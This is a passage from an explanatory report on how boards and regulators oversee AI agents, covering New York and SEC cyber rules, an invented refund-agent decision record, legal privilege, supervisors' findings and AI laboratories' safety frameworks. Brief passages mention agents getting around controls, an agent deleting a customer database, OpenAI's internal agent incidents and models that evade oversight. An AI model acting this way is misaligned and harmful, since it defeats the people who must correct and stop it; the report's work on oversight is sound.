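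By 15 April, the firm must either certify that it materially complied during the previous year or acknowledge that it didn't. An acknowledgment names each section the firm failed to meet and gives a timetable for fixing the failures. The highest-ranking executive and the CISO sign the statement, and the firm keeps the supporting records for five years. The general counsel doesn't have to sign, but should read the statement before it goes out.

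The access rule has a gap for AI agents. Firms must review "all user access privileges" at least once a year, but the regulation defines an authorised user as a person. The definition mentions "agents", but it means people or companies that act for the firm, so a literal reader could leave software agents out of the review. That would be a mistake, because their accounts are easy to forget. Abandoned agents don't go through an exit interview as departing employees do, so they may keep their passwords for years.

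Part 500 also requires firms to update their risk assessment whenever a change in business or technology materially changes their cyber risk. Giving an agent access to customers' accounts could easily do that. In May 2026 the department sent firms two letters about advanced AI models that find and exploit weaknesses faster. According to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026), the department asked firms to check whether their Part 500 programmes are still adequate. Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* says the letters create no new duties but preview what examiners will expect.

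### The SEC's incident deadline

A listed US company must disclose a cyber incident on Form 8-K, the form for important events between regular reports, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can allow a later filing to protect national security or public safety.

An agent's mistake can be a cyber incident even without an attacker. In the release adopting the rules, the SEC (2023) explains that an accidental occurrence may count, such as a company exposing customers' data by mistake. The definition covers events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or information, including systems it uses but a supplier owns. The deletion of a customer database by an agent would probably qualify. Refunds issued for the wrong orders are a harder case,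 because the money is gone but the systems and data may be intact.

Materiality depends on whether a reasonable shareholder would consider the information important. A $100,000 loss would rarely matter to a large retailer's shareholders, but a leak of a million customers' addresses might, even if its direct cost were lower.

The SEC requires companies to disclose each year how the board oversees cyber risk and what role management plays in handling it. The SEC also proposed making companies disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise, but dropped the idea, partly because it accepted that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy often oversee such matters well.

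These requirements may change. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), sent by five trade associations in April, asks the SEC to reconsider both the incident deadline and the annual descriptions. According to freewritings.law's summary, the associations object that the deadline forces companies to report while an attack may still be under way, and that the annual descriptions have become boilerplate that tells investors little. The same boilerplate would be just as useless to a board in an internal report.

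New York's 72-hour period and the SEC's four business days both start with a decision, so a company that never decides may never trigger either deadline. It should therefore set its own deadline for deciding. For example, the CISO could tell the general counsel about any serious incident within four hours, and the two could decide within another 24 whether it is reportable. They should record the time of that decision even if the answer is no. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach at least 29 days before it told the Australians, and such a deadline would have forced someone to decide much sooner.

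### Trigger reviews

The register entry lists the events that reopen it. For each event, the company needs to decide who reviews the agent and what the agent may do in the meantime.

| Event | Until the review is finished | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier announces a new model | The agent stays on the old one, or an employee approves every refund | CISO |
| Someone requests a new tool or permission | The tool stays off | CISO |
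| The agent will serve customers in another country | It serves only existing markets | General counsel |
| Another program wants to read the agent's records | The program gets no access | The agent's owner |
| The agent gets around a control | The agent stops and nobody deletes its logs | CISO and general counsel |
| An outsider reports harm by the agent | Someone contacts the outsider the same day | General counsel |
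| A similar agent fails at another company | The agent continues for up to a week | CISO |

A supplier may also change a model without announcing it. The retailer can save 200 old refund requests, run them through the agent every night without issuing any refunds, and start a review if the answers change noticeably. This won't detect every change.

If every small update leads to a meeting, staff will soon treat the reviews as a formality. Most updates can go through automatic tests first, with a full review only if the agent fails one or gains a new ability. A change to what the agent is allowed to do should always get a full review, because passing old tests doesn't show that the agent will use a new permission well.

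### What goes in a decision record?

The risk register describes a risk, and the decision record shows who accepted it. The record needs to state the action permitted, the limit, the evidence seen, any dissent, the conditions, the owner and an expiry date. An invented request to the retailer's board illustrates why each is useful.

On 3 March, Joan Becker, the head of customer service, asks to raise the refund agent's cap from $200 to $300. The agent sends about five refunds an hour for approval, and three of them are between $200 and $300. Each approval takes three minutes, so the change would save nine minutes of work an hour, or about $6,000 a year, and customers would get their money sooner. The board's tolerance statement sets the cap at $200, so managers can't approve the change themselves.

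On paper, the exposure is $99,000 with either cap, which is three hours of refunds at the hourly limit of $33,000.

On 10 March, the CISO tests the detection time. The clerk is at lunch when the faulty refunds appear, and the deputy, Tom Hale, doesn't have the password for the off switch. The agent runs for 3 hours and 40 minutes. A fault could use up the hourly total four times in that period, once in each of the first three hours and again in the last 40 minutes, for a loss of $132,000. The retailer's possible loss was therefore above its $100,000 tolerance before anyone asked for a higher cap.

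Hale gets a password, and Becker has the hourly total lowered to $24,000 that afternoon, since managers can tighten a limit without asking the board. Four times $24,000 is $96,000, which is within the tolerance.

The general counsel finds that the insurer may refuse a claim unless the retailer tells it about the higher cap in advance. The CISO still opposes the change, because nobody has tested the agent with forged messages, and a thief with 50 customer accounts could collect $15,000 instead of $10,000. The board receives this objection with the request and decides on 24 March.

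| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action permitted | The refund agent may issue refunds of up to $300 without human validation |
| Limit | $24,000 in any 60 minutes, across all agents and employees |
| Evidence seen | Detection test of 10 March (3 hours 40 minutes); 2,000 earlier test refunds, none above $200 |
| Dissent | The CISO would keep the $200 cap until the agent passes tests with forged messages |
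| Conditions | The agent passes 300 new tests, including forged messages and refunds of $200 to $300; the insurer confirms cover in writing |
| Owner | Joan Becker; deputy Tom Hale |
| Expiry date | 30 September. The cap then returns to $200 unless the board renews it. |

Recording the dissent lets directors see what the agreed recommendation would have hidden, and here it led to the first condition. The expiry date works only if someone sets it in the payment provider's system. If the retailer relies on Becker to remember it, the higher cap will probably last until the next incident.

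The board's minute can be short because it refers to the record:

> The board considered management's request to raise the refund agent's cap to $300. The CISO reported that a test on 10 March had shown exposure of $132,000, above the board's tolerance, and that management had reduced it to $96,000 the same day. The CISO opposed the higher cap until tests covered forged messages. Directors asked about insurance and about the deputy's ability to stop the agent. The board approved the cap until 30 September, subject to the conditions in the decision record. Joan Becker will report the test results to the risk committee.

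A saving of $6,000 a year hardly justifies this much of a board's attention. The directors might reasonably remove the $200 figure from their statement and let managers set it, as long as the exposure stays within the tolerance. The review was still worthwhile because it showed that the old limit wasn't working.

### What do the Boeing ruling and Section 220 mean for minutes?

The second Boeing ruling should encourage directors to keep a detailed record. Debevoise concludes that recording each risk, along with its diagnosis, owner and response, helped the company's defence. A minute that reads "Management reported on AI risks and a discussion followed" includes no diagnosis, owner or response, so it is evidence of a meeting but not that anyone dealt with the problem.

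Shareholders often see these minutes before they sue. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Larkin and colleagues note that shareholders continue to build oversight claims from what they find. Until 2025, courts sometimes also let them see emails. Amendments adopted in March 2025 define the records mostly as formal documents, including board and committee minutes and the materials directors received in connection with their decisions. The amendments also require shareholders to describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity.

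A shareholder with a proper purpose could probably see the decision record for the refund cap, because it went to the directors before they voted. The shareholder would not normally be able to see a chat in which two engineers worry about the agent, at least at this stage.

Companies don't benefit from keeping poor minutes under the narrower definition. If a company has no board minutes, a court can order it to produce equivalent records, which might include emails. Shareholders can also get other specific records if they show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those records are essential. Lipton and colleagues identify failure to produce records of active board supervision as one of the main aggravating factors in the cases that survived dismissal. In one, *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the court inferred from gaps in the company's records that its audit committee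 had met only rarely.

Section 220 also doesn't affect what a regulator can demand or what the other side can obtain once a lawsuit begins. Customers who sue over wrong refunds may get the engineers' chat through ordinary discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* describes the court's view of liability as apparently narrower than in other recent cases. Later rulings may be less generous to directors, so a board shouldn't assume that a thick file will always protect it. The file is most useful if it shows that someone dealt with each warning.

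### When does legal privilege protect a review?

US law offers two main protections for documents like these. Attorney-client privilege covers confential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so the retailer can withhold its lawyer's opinion on the detection test but not the fact that the agent ran for 3 hours and 40 minutes.

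The closest precedents are rulings about reports on data breaches. All come from federal trial courts, so they don't bind other judges, and none involved an AI agent.

| Case | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target (2015) | Ran one investigation for its lawyers and a separate one for the business | The court protected most of the lawyers' investigation, but not the chief executive's updates to the board |
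| Experian (2017) | Its outside lawyers hired the investigators and kept the full report from the incident response team | Protected |
| Capital One (2020) | Put an existing security contractor under its lawyers to do much the same work, then shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant | Not protected |
| Clark Hill (2021) | This law firm gave its report to IT staff and the FBI, and used it for more than legal advice | Not protected |
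| Rutter's (2021) | This chain of convenience stores commissioned a report to find out whether a breach had occurred | Not protected |

The courts that refused protection mostly asked whether the company would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. A company would almost always need scheduled reviews of an agent anyway, so the monthly, quarterly and yearly reviews are unlikely to be privileged. Sending a copy to the general counsel or writing "privileged" at the top doesn't change that.

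If the general counsel writes a separate memo on whether the retailer would be liable for a leak, that memo is probably privileged, as long as the retailer keeps it confidential. After a serious incident, the retailer could follow Target and run two investigations. Engineers would run the first, in which they would find and fix the fault and write a report that anyone might later read. Outside lawyers would run the second to prepare for a lawsuit, under their own contract and budget, and would share their report with few people.

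Too much secrecy can prevent repairs. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on interviews with lawyers, insurers and investigators. They found that lawyers trying to preserve privilege often told investigators not to recommend security improvements, and sometimes not to write a report. If the retailer did the same to protect itself in one lawsuit, Becker might never learn why her agent failed, which would make another lawsuit more likely.

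### Do written warnings become evidence?

Some lawyers would prefer the CISO to raise concerns by phone, because a written warning can show that the company knew about a danger. A sentence written in haste may also sound much worse in court.

In October 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules* describes this as the first time the SEC had charged a CISO. The complaint quoted an internal presentation that called the company's remote access "not very secure". In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let a fraud claim proceed over a website statement that described much better security than the company's internal documents did. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025, after the company and Brown had spent two years defending themselves.

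The surviving claim concerned the difference between what SolarWinds knew and what it told customers. An accurate website would have made that claim harder to prove and helped customers, while fewer internal warnings would only have made it harder to prove. The general counsel should therefore compare the company's public statements about its agents with the CISO's findings every quarter.

Warnings kept out of formal reports also remain in other records. The refund agent's log shows when each refund went out, the supplier has its own copies, and employees will discuss the fault in chats and emails. Without a formal report, the company loses the document that shows its response. It also can't delete the other records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, because courts punish the destruction of evidence. For firms under Part 500, the CISO's yearly report must be in writing.

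A written warning is most damaging when nobody acts on it. If the retailer's file contained only the test result of $132,000, a customer's lawyer could argue that the company knew its limit had failed and did nothing. Because the same page also records the new hourly total and Hale's password, the file shows that the company found the fault and fixed it that afternoon. Lipton and colleagues also warn that a rulebook "will hurt, not help" if nobody follows it.

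Every warning should therefore end with a decision to fix the problem, accept it or reject the warning, recorded with a reason and the name of the person who made it. Accepting a problem is legitimate when the risk is small, but a director should be comfortable seeing the reason in print. A judge can follow a reason such as "Tests with forged messages would cost $8,000, and the most a thief could take is $10,000", even if it later proves wrong.

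The CISO should also write down what happened, without guessing at blame or legal consequences. Becker can see what to fix from "The agent ran for 3 hours and 40 minutes because the deputy had no password", but not from "We are grossly negligent", which is a judgment the CISO isn't qualified to make. A CISO who thinks the company may be breaking the law should ask the general counsel for advice in a separate message, which is much more likely to be privileged.

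## What do companies and AI laboratories do now?

The refund agent's limits, tests and decision record are invented, and few real companies publish anything comparable. The best evidence on ordinary companies comes from supervisors, who can ask for documents and question the staff who wrote them. Surveys cover far more companies but rely on what managers choose to report. AI laboratories publish long safety policies, but few outsiders can check them.

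### What did Australia's regulator find?

In late 2025 APRA examined how a group of large Australian banks, insurers and pension funds used AI. All were adopting it, and many were trying or introducing it in areas such as software engineering, insurance claims, loan applications and fraud detection. Most accepted that existing rules covered AI, but few had working procedures for applying those rules to it.

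Some staff used AI tools outside the approved controls. The most important finding for a board that wants to limit its agents is that, in many cases, firms relied mainly on written policy or checks after the fact and lacked technical restrictions to prevent this. Knight Capital's $2 million limit had the same weakness, because nothing connected it to the orders.

APRA also found that companies had not yet adapted their identity and access management systems to agents. These systems were designed for employees, who join, change jobs and leave. An agent may run under the account of the engineer who set it up, with all the engineer's permissions, and the log will show the engineer's name. A CISO can't test what an agent can do if the company can't tell the agent's actions from a person's.

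The firms mostly checked AI at a single point in time or by sampling. APRA considers this poorly suited to models that change and degrade, and found that few firms monitored models continuously to catch such changes promptly. Regular sampling can still find widespread faults, but a sample taken at launch does not cover a new model that the supplier installs six months later.

Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, especially agents, so they often reviewed systems only after they were in use. This weakens the second and third lines of defence. The boards also relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries, their main source of information. A vendor can tell directors how accurate its product is on average, but it doesn't know how much money the product could move out of a particular bank's accounts before anyone stopped it.

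Some firms depended on one supplier for many uses of AI, and few had tested how they would replace it. There was little evidence of contract terms on audit rights, model updates or incident notices. A firm with one supplier and no tested replacement might have to choose between running an agent it no longer trusts and stopping several services at once.

The letter names no firms and uses words such as "few" and "many" instead of counts. APRA chose large institutions, which probably have better controls than most companies. The findings are a year old, and some of these firms must have improved since. Even so, the findings are stronger evidence than a survey because the firms did not assess themselves.

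### What do banks record about their agents?

The case studies in the Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation report give a more favourable picture. At some large international banks, the AI inventory records each system's purpose, risk rating, dependencies, approvals and responsible staff. The inventory software may also track unresolved problems and stop a project at set checkpoints. For agents, banks have added to the inventory each agent's identifier, components and guardrails, and the tools it can access.

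Some banks build an agent once and use it for several jobs, so they have started to record risks for each agent as well as for each use. The more advanced banks "certify" an agent, which means that staff review it and approve it for use within set limits. The bank's inventory records the agent's status and permitted scope, so a department that wants to reuse it can see what the bank has already approved.

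Certification is the closest real practice to the retailer's tolerance statement, but a certificate only records an agent's permitted scope, and the case study doesn't show whether any bank's systems enforce that scope. Certifying agents one by one also doesn't cover what two of them can do together.

Other financial institutions use AI more narrowly and allow staff to use only specified tools through prescribed platforms. This is less ambitious than an agent programme but easier to enforce. One large bank tested a new trading model and postponed its launch after finding that it did not consistently beat the older one and that its training data did not represent live conditions. The model was not an agent, but acting on a bad test result is better evidence of control than having an inventory.

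A third bank created a central AI group that reports to the chief executive. The group chooses which uses of AI to prioritise, coordinates their launch and makes sure that departments apply risk and security standards consistently. It therefore both promotes AI and helps restrain it. To keep risk management separate from development, the bank would need another team to challenge the group.

The Board chose these anonymous banks to illustrate good practice, so the examples don't show how common the practice is. Some financial groups have set numerical targets for adopting AI, covering productivity and costs. The accounts of their strategies and inventories include no numerical limit on how much an agent may lose.

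### What do surveys of boards measure?

Directors often see AI survey figures in slide decks without the questions respondents were asked. The table gives five results from 2024 and 2025, taken from two editions of McKinsey's *The State of AI*, EY's Responsible AI Pulse survey, the *Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* of the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), and PwC's *Annual Corporate Directors Survey*.

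| Sponsor | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 1,491 people in 101 countries, July 2024 | Where companies used generative AI, 27% said staff reviewed everything it produced before use |
| McKinsey | 1,993 people in 105 countries, June and July 2025 | 23% said their company was scaling up agents somewhere in the business; another 39% were experimenting |
| EY | 975 senior executives in 21 countries, August and September 2025 | 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks; 64% put them above $1 million |
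| NACD | Directors of US public companies, 2025 | 62% set aside time for the full board to discuss AI; 27% had added AI to a committee's charter |
| PwC | Directors of US public companies, 2025 | 35% said their board had made AI part of its oversight role |

The NACD and PwC figures can both be right, because a board can discuss AI without overseeing it. A presentation on how competitors use chatbots would count towards the 62%. The 27% figure is more informative because somebody can check a committee charter.

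The risks behind EY's 99% figure included breaches of regulations and missed sustainability goals as well as faulty outputs, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly every large company has lost money through an agent. The executives also estimated the losses themselves. McKinsey, EY and PwC all sell advice on AI, and NACD sells training to directors, so each benefits if readers conclude that boards need help. That interest can influence which questions the organizations ask and which results they put in the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false.

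None of these questions covers whether the board has set a limit on what an agent may do without human validation. McKinsey's question about review comes closest, but it concerns text and other content, and it doesn't cover how well staff review it. An executive may also believe that staff approve every action when some have turned off approval requests, as many Claude Code users did.

EY's Center for Board Matters read the public filings of Fortune 100 companies and found that 48% mentioned AI risk as part of the board's oversight in 2025, up from 16% a year earlier. Companies choose that wording carefully because investors may rely on it. But a company can easily copy a sentence from a competitor's filing or add "including artificial intelligence" to a list of risks its board already oversees.

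A more useful survey would ask directors for the largest loss their company's agents could cause before someone stopped them, and when that figure was last tested, because an untested figure is an estimate rather than a limit.

### How do AI laboratories define too much risk?

AI laboratories have an unusual reason to limit agents. Their staff often use new models before the public does, and an agent that writes code or runs experiments inside a laboratory can reach systems that no customer's agent could. OpenAI's incidents all involved such agents.

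After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the French nonprofit SaferAI, scores these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A score of 10% means that a company barely acknowledges a criterion, and 100% means that it meets the highest standard.

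Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the gap doesn't depend on new research.

The companies scored especially low on risk tolerance. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI sets a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Neither states what probability of such harm it would accept, and no company describes how it arrived at its tolerance.

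The retailer's $100,000 tolerance has no probability attached either, but the retailer does not need one, because its payment provider enforces a maximum that makes a larger loss from refunds practically impossible. A laboratory has no similar way to cap the deaths from a biological weapon, so if it accepts any chance of helping somebody build one, it has to decide how large a chance is too large.

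The thresholds in these frameworks mostly describe dangerous abilities, such as automating a cyberattack on a well-protected company, and the safeguards a model with those abilities needs. They don't specify which commands an agent may run without human validation, so an agent could delete a customer's database without its laboratory crossing any threshold.

Stelling and colleagues judged the companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. They also gave credit for having a process, even a poor one. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third, but readers can check for favouritism in the published reasons for each score.

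Two examples suggest that a company can easily weaken its written thresholds. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final version without them. OpenAI and Anthropic both included clauses that let them consider competitors' behaviour. Anthropic's clause said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had already released an equally dangerous model without them. A retailer's board would be unlikely to accept larger losses from its own refund agent because a rival's agent had no cap.

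The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June, is more recent but less detailed. It found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". For safety frameworks, the institute gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, and it failed DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but its main complaints match SaferAI's.

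### Who can stop an agent at a laboratory?

The published frameworks are clearest about whether to train or release a model. Most of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their rules on these decisions. The frameworks are much less clear about who may stop a running agent.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. Stelling and colleagues say that leaders may also decide without the group, but the board may reverse their decisions. They gave OpenAI 90% for its board committee and gave nine of the twelve companies they scored 10% or less.

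OpenAI also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the framework's Critical threshold, even if the company does not plan to release it. This matters for internal agents because they could already be in use before a rule that applied only at release took effect.

OpenAI showed that it can stop a large project when it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it also tightened sandboxes, network access and permissions, and began preparing a new version of its framework. The pause was probably expensive, which makes it more convincing than a promise. But it came weeks after the attack, and even a strong board committee can't act on an alert that on-call staff resolve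 on their own, as they did in June.

Anthropic's policy has changed several times since SaferAI scored it. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions, and the officer's duties included approving training and deployment. Their reports went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of Anthropic's directors. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% each for having such an officer and for the trust, but only 25% for board committees, because it had no committee dedicated to risk.

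Version 2.2 also let employees report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer could go to directors. Ordinary companies could easily copy this. A clerk who sees a colleague disable a control on the refund agent may not want to report it to the manager who asked for the change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has sections on risk reports, external review and governance. It is the fifth version since 24 February. Anthropic publishes most versions with the changes marked, so outsiders can see when a limit changes. This is good practice, but an auditor checking a year's compliance would have to apply several sets of rules.

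Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. It refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether these bodies advise or decide. They scored the company 12% for governance. An update in September 2025 extended the framework's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research, where a laboratory's own agents are likely to matter most. The update doesn't identify an employee who could switch such an agent off.

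| Company | Who decides | Who can check the decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leaders, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | A board committee, which can reverse it |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which receive the reports |
| Google DeepMind | Not clearly stated | Unspecified governance bodies |

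None of these people will probably be watching an agent overnight, when a laboratory still needs someone who can switch it off, as the retailer's deputy can. Of the twelve companies, NVIDIA came closest to testing such an arrangement by committing to regular safety drills.

### What do the EU's code and California's SB 53 require?

Two sets of rules now give these frameworks some legal force. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company can sign it to show that it complies with binding duties in the AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million.

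| Subject | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | The company defines measurable risk tiers, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable | The company publishes how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Internal use | Risk assessment covers the model's development and use as well as its release | The framework covers risks from internal use, including a model that evades oversight; regular summaries go to the state |
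| Board | The company assigns responsibility for oversight, for example to a board committee | No specific duty for the board; the company describes its internal governance |
| Penalty | Fines under the AI Act, which the European Commission can impose since August 2026 | Up to $1 million for each violation |

The code is stricter about acceptable risk because a company that finds the risk unacceptable must act, for example by adding safeguards or withholding the model. But the company still chooses its own risk tiers. The AI Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, so it may not cover a model kept inside the company.

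SB 53 is stronger on internal use. By default, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months. This is one of the few rules that require a company to report regularly to an outsider on the risks of its own agents. The rule covers only catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Most of OpenAI's published incidents would fall far below that threshold.

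A developer can also be fined under SB 53 for breaking its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The rule makes a company's commitments enforceable, but it also gives lawyers a reason to write commitments that are hard to break. For example, it is easier to show that a company failed to stop an agent within 15 minutes than that it failed to take "appropriate and timely measures".

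Perhaps for this reason, some laboratories keep two documents. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices align with the California law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The older *Preparedness Framework* still covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, alongside a scaling policy that Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary. A board or customer that relies on a laboratory's stricter promise should check which document contains it.

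### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

The most prominent dispute about a laboratory's limits concerns Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause on its own. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

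The documents support the criticism about pausing. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Version 3.0 replaced that approach. The Future of Life Institute likewise faults the frameworks for having "weak teeth".

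Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. As GovAI summarises it, a company that slowed down alone would fall behind the others. This is a serious argument, because the world may be no safer if a careful laboratory stops and a careless one takes its place. But every laboratory can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause. Accepting it also requires outsiders to trust Anthropic's judgement of how careless its rivals are.

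Anthropic's old promise to halt was weaker than the dispute suggests. Version 2.2 already contained the clause about competitors, and Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic only 50% for its commitment to halt, the same as OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The new policy relies mostly on the clause about competitors.

The episode shows other boards that a limit can fail without anyone breaking it, because the people who set it can change it. Anthropic changed its policy openly and gave its reasons. The retailer's board could also raise its tolerance from $100,000 to $1 million the week before its agents would have exceeded the lower limit. A record of who asked for the change, and what the company would have given up by keeping the old limit, at least lets others judge the decision.

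### Who can show that a limit works?

AI laboratories have published far more about their limits than ordinary companies have. OpenAI publishes which abilities it considers dangerous, while a bank's risk appetite for agents is usually confidential. But the laboratories' limits mostly concern models, and the banks' certificates and approval rules deal more directly with what an agent may do day to day.

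| | Banks and insurers | AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits | Some certify agents for a permitted scope; the boundaries are rarely public | Public thresholds for dangerous abilities; few for individual actions |
| Who can look inside | Supervisors with legal powers | Invited evaluators and auditors; regulators under newer laws |
| Evidence that limits hold | APRA found many firms relying on policy or later checks | OpenAI's incidents show failures; its August pause shows that it can act |

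Rules are easier to enforce on banks because supervisors can inspect them without their consent, as the Australian review did, with unflattering results. METR, by contrast, could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only for a period that OpenAI set. Even planned audits can be narrow. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's yearly outside reviews covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that Anthropic wrote a report on a model's safeguards without testing whether the safeguards work. G42 promised yearly external audits of compliance, while seven of the twelve companies did not mention internal audit.

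The laboratories run many more agents than other companies and test them in harder conditions, and OpenAI also searched old runs for problems. The laboratories' long list of public incidents therefore doesn't prove that they control agents worse.

Companies and AI laboratories do not routinely publish the most useful evidence, which is how their limits on agents performed when tested. A bank could report how many payments above the threshold its systems blocked last quarter, including payments planted as tests. A laboratory could report how long staff took to stop an agent in an unannounced drill. A customer could ask for either figure before signing a contract, and a supplier that has run the test can easily provide it.
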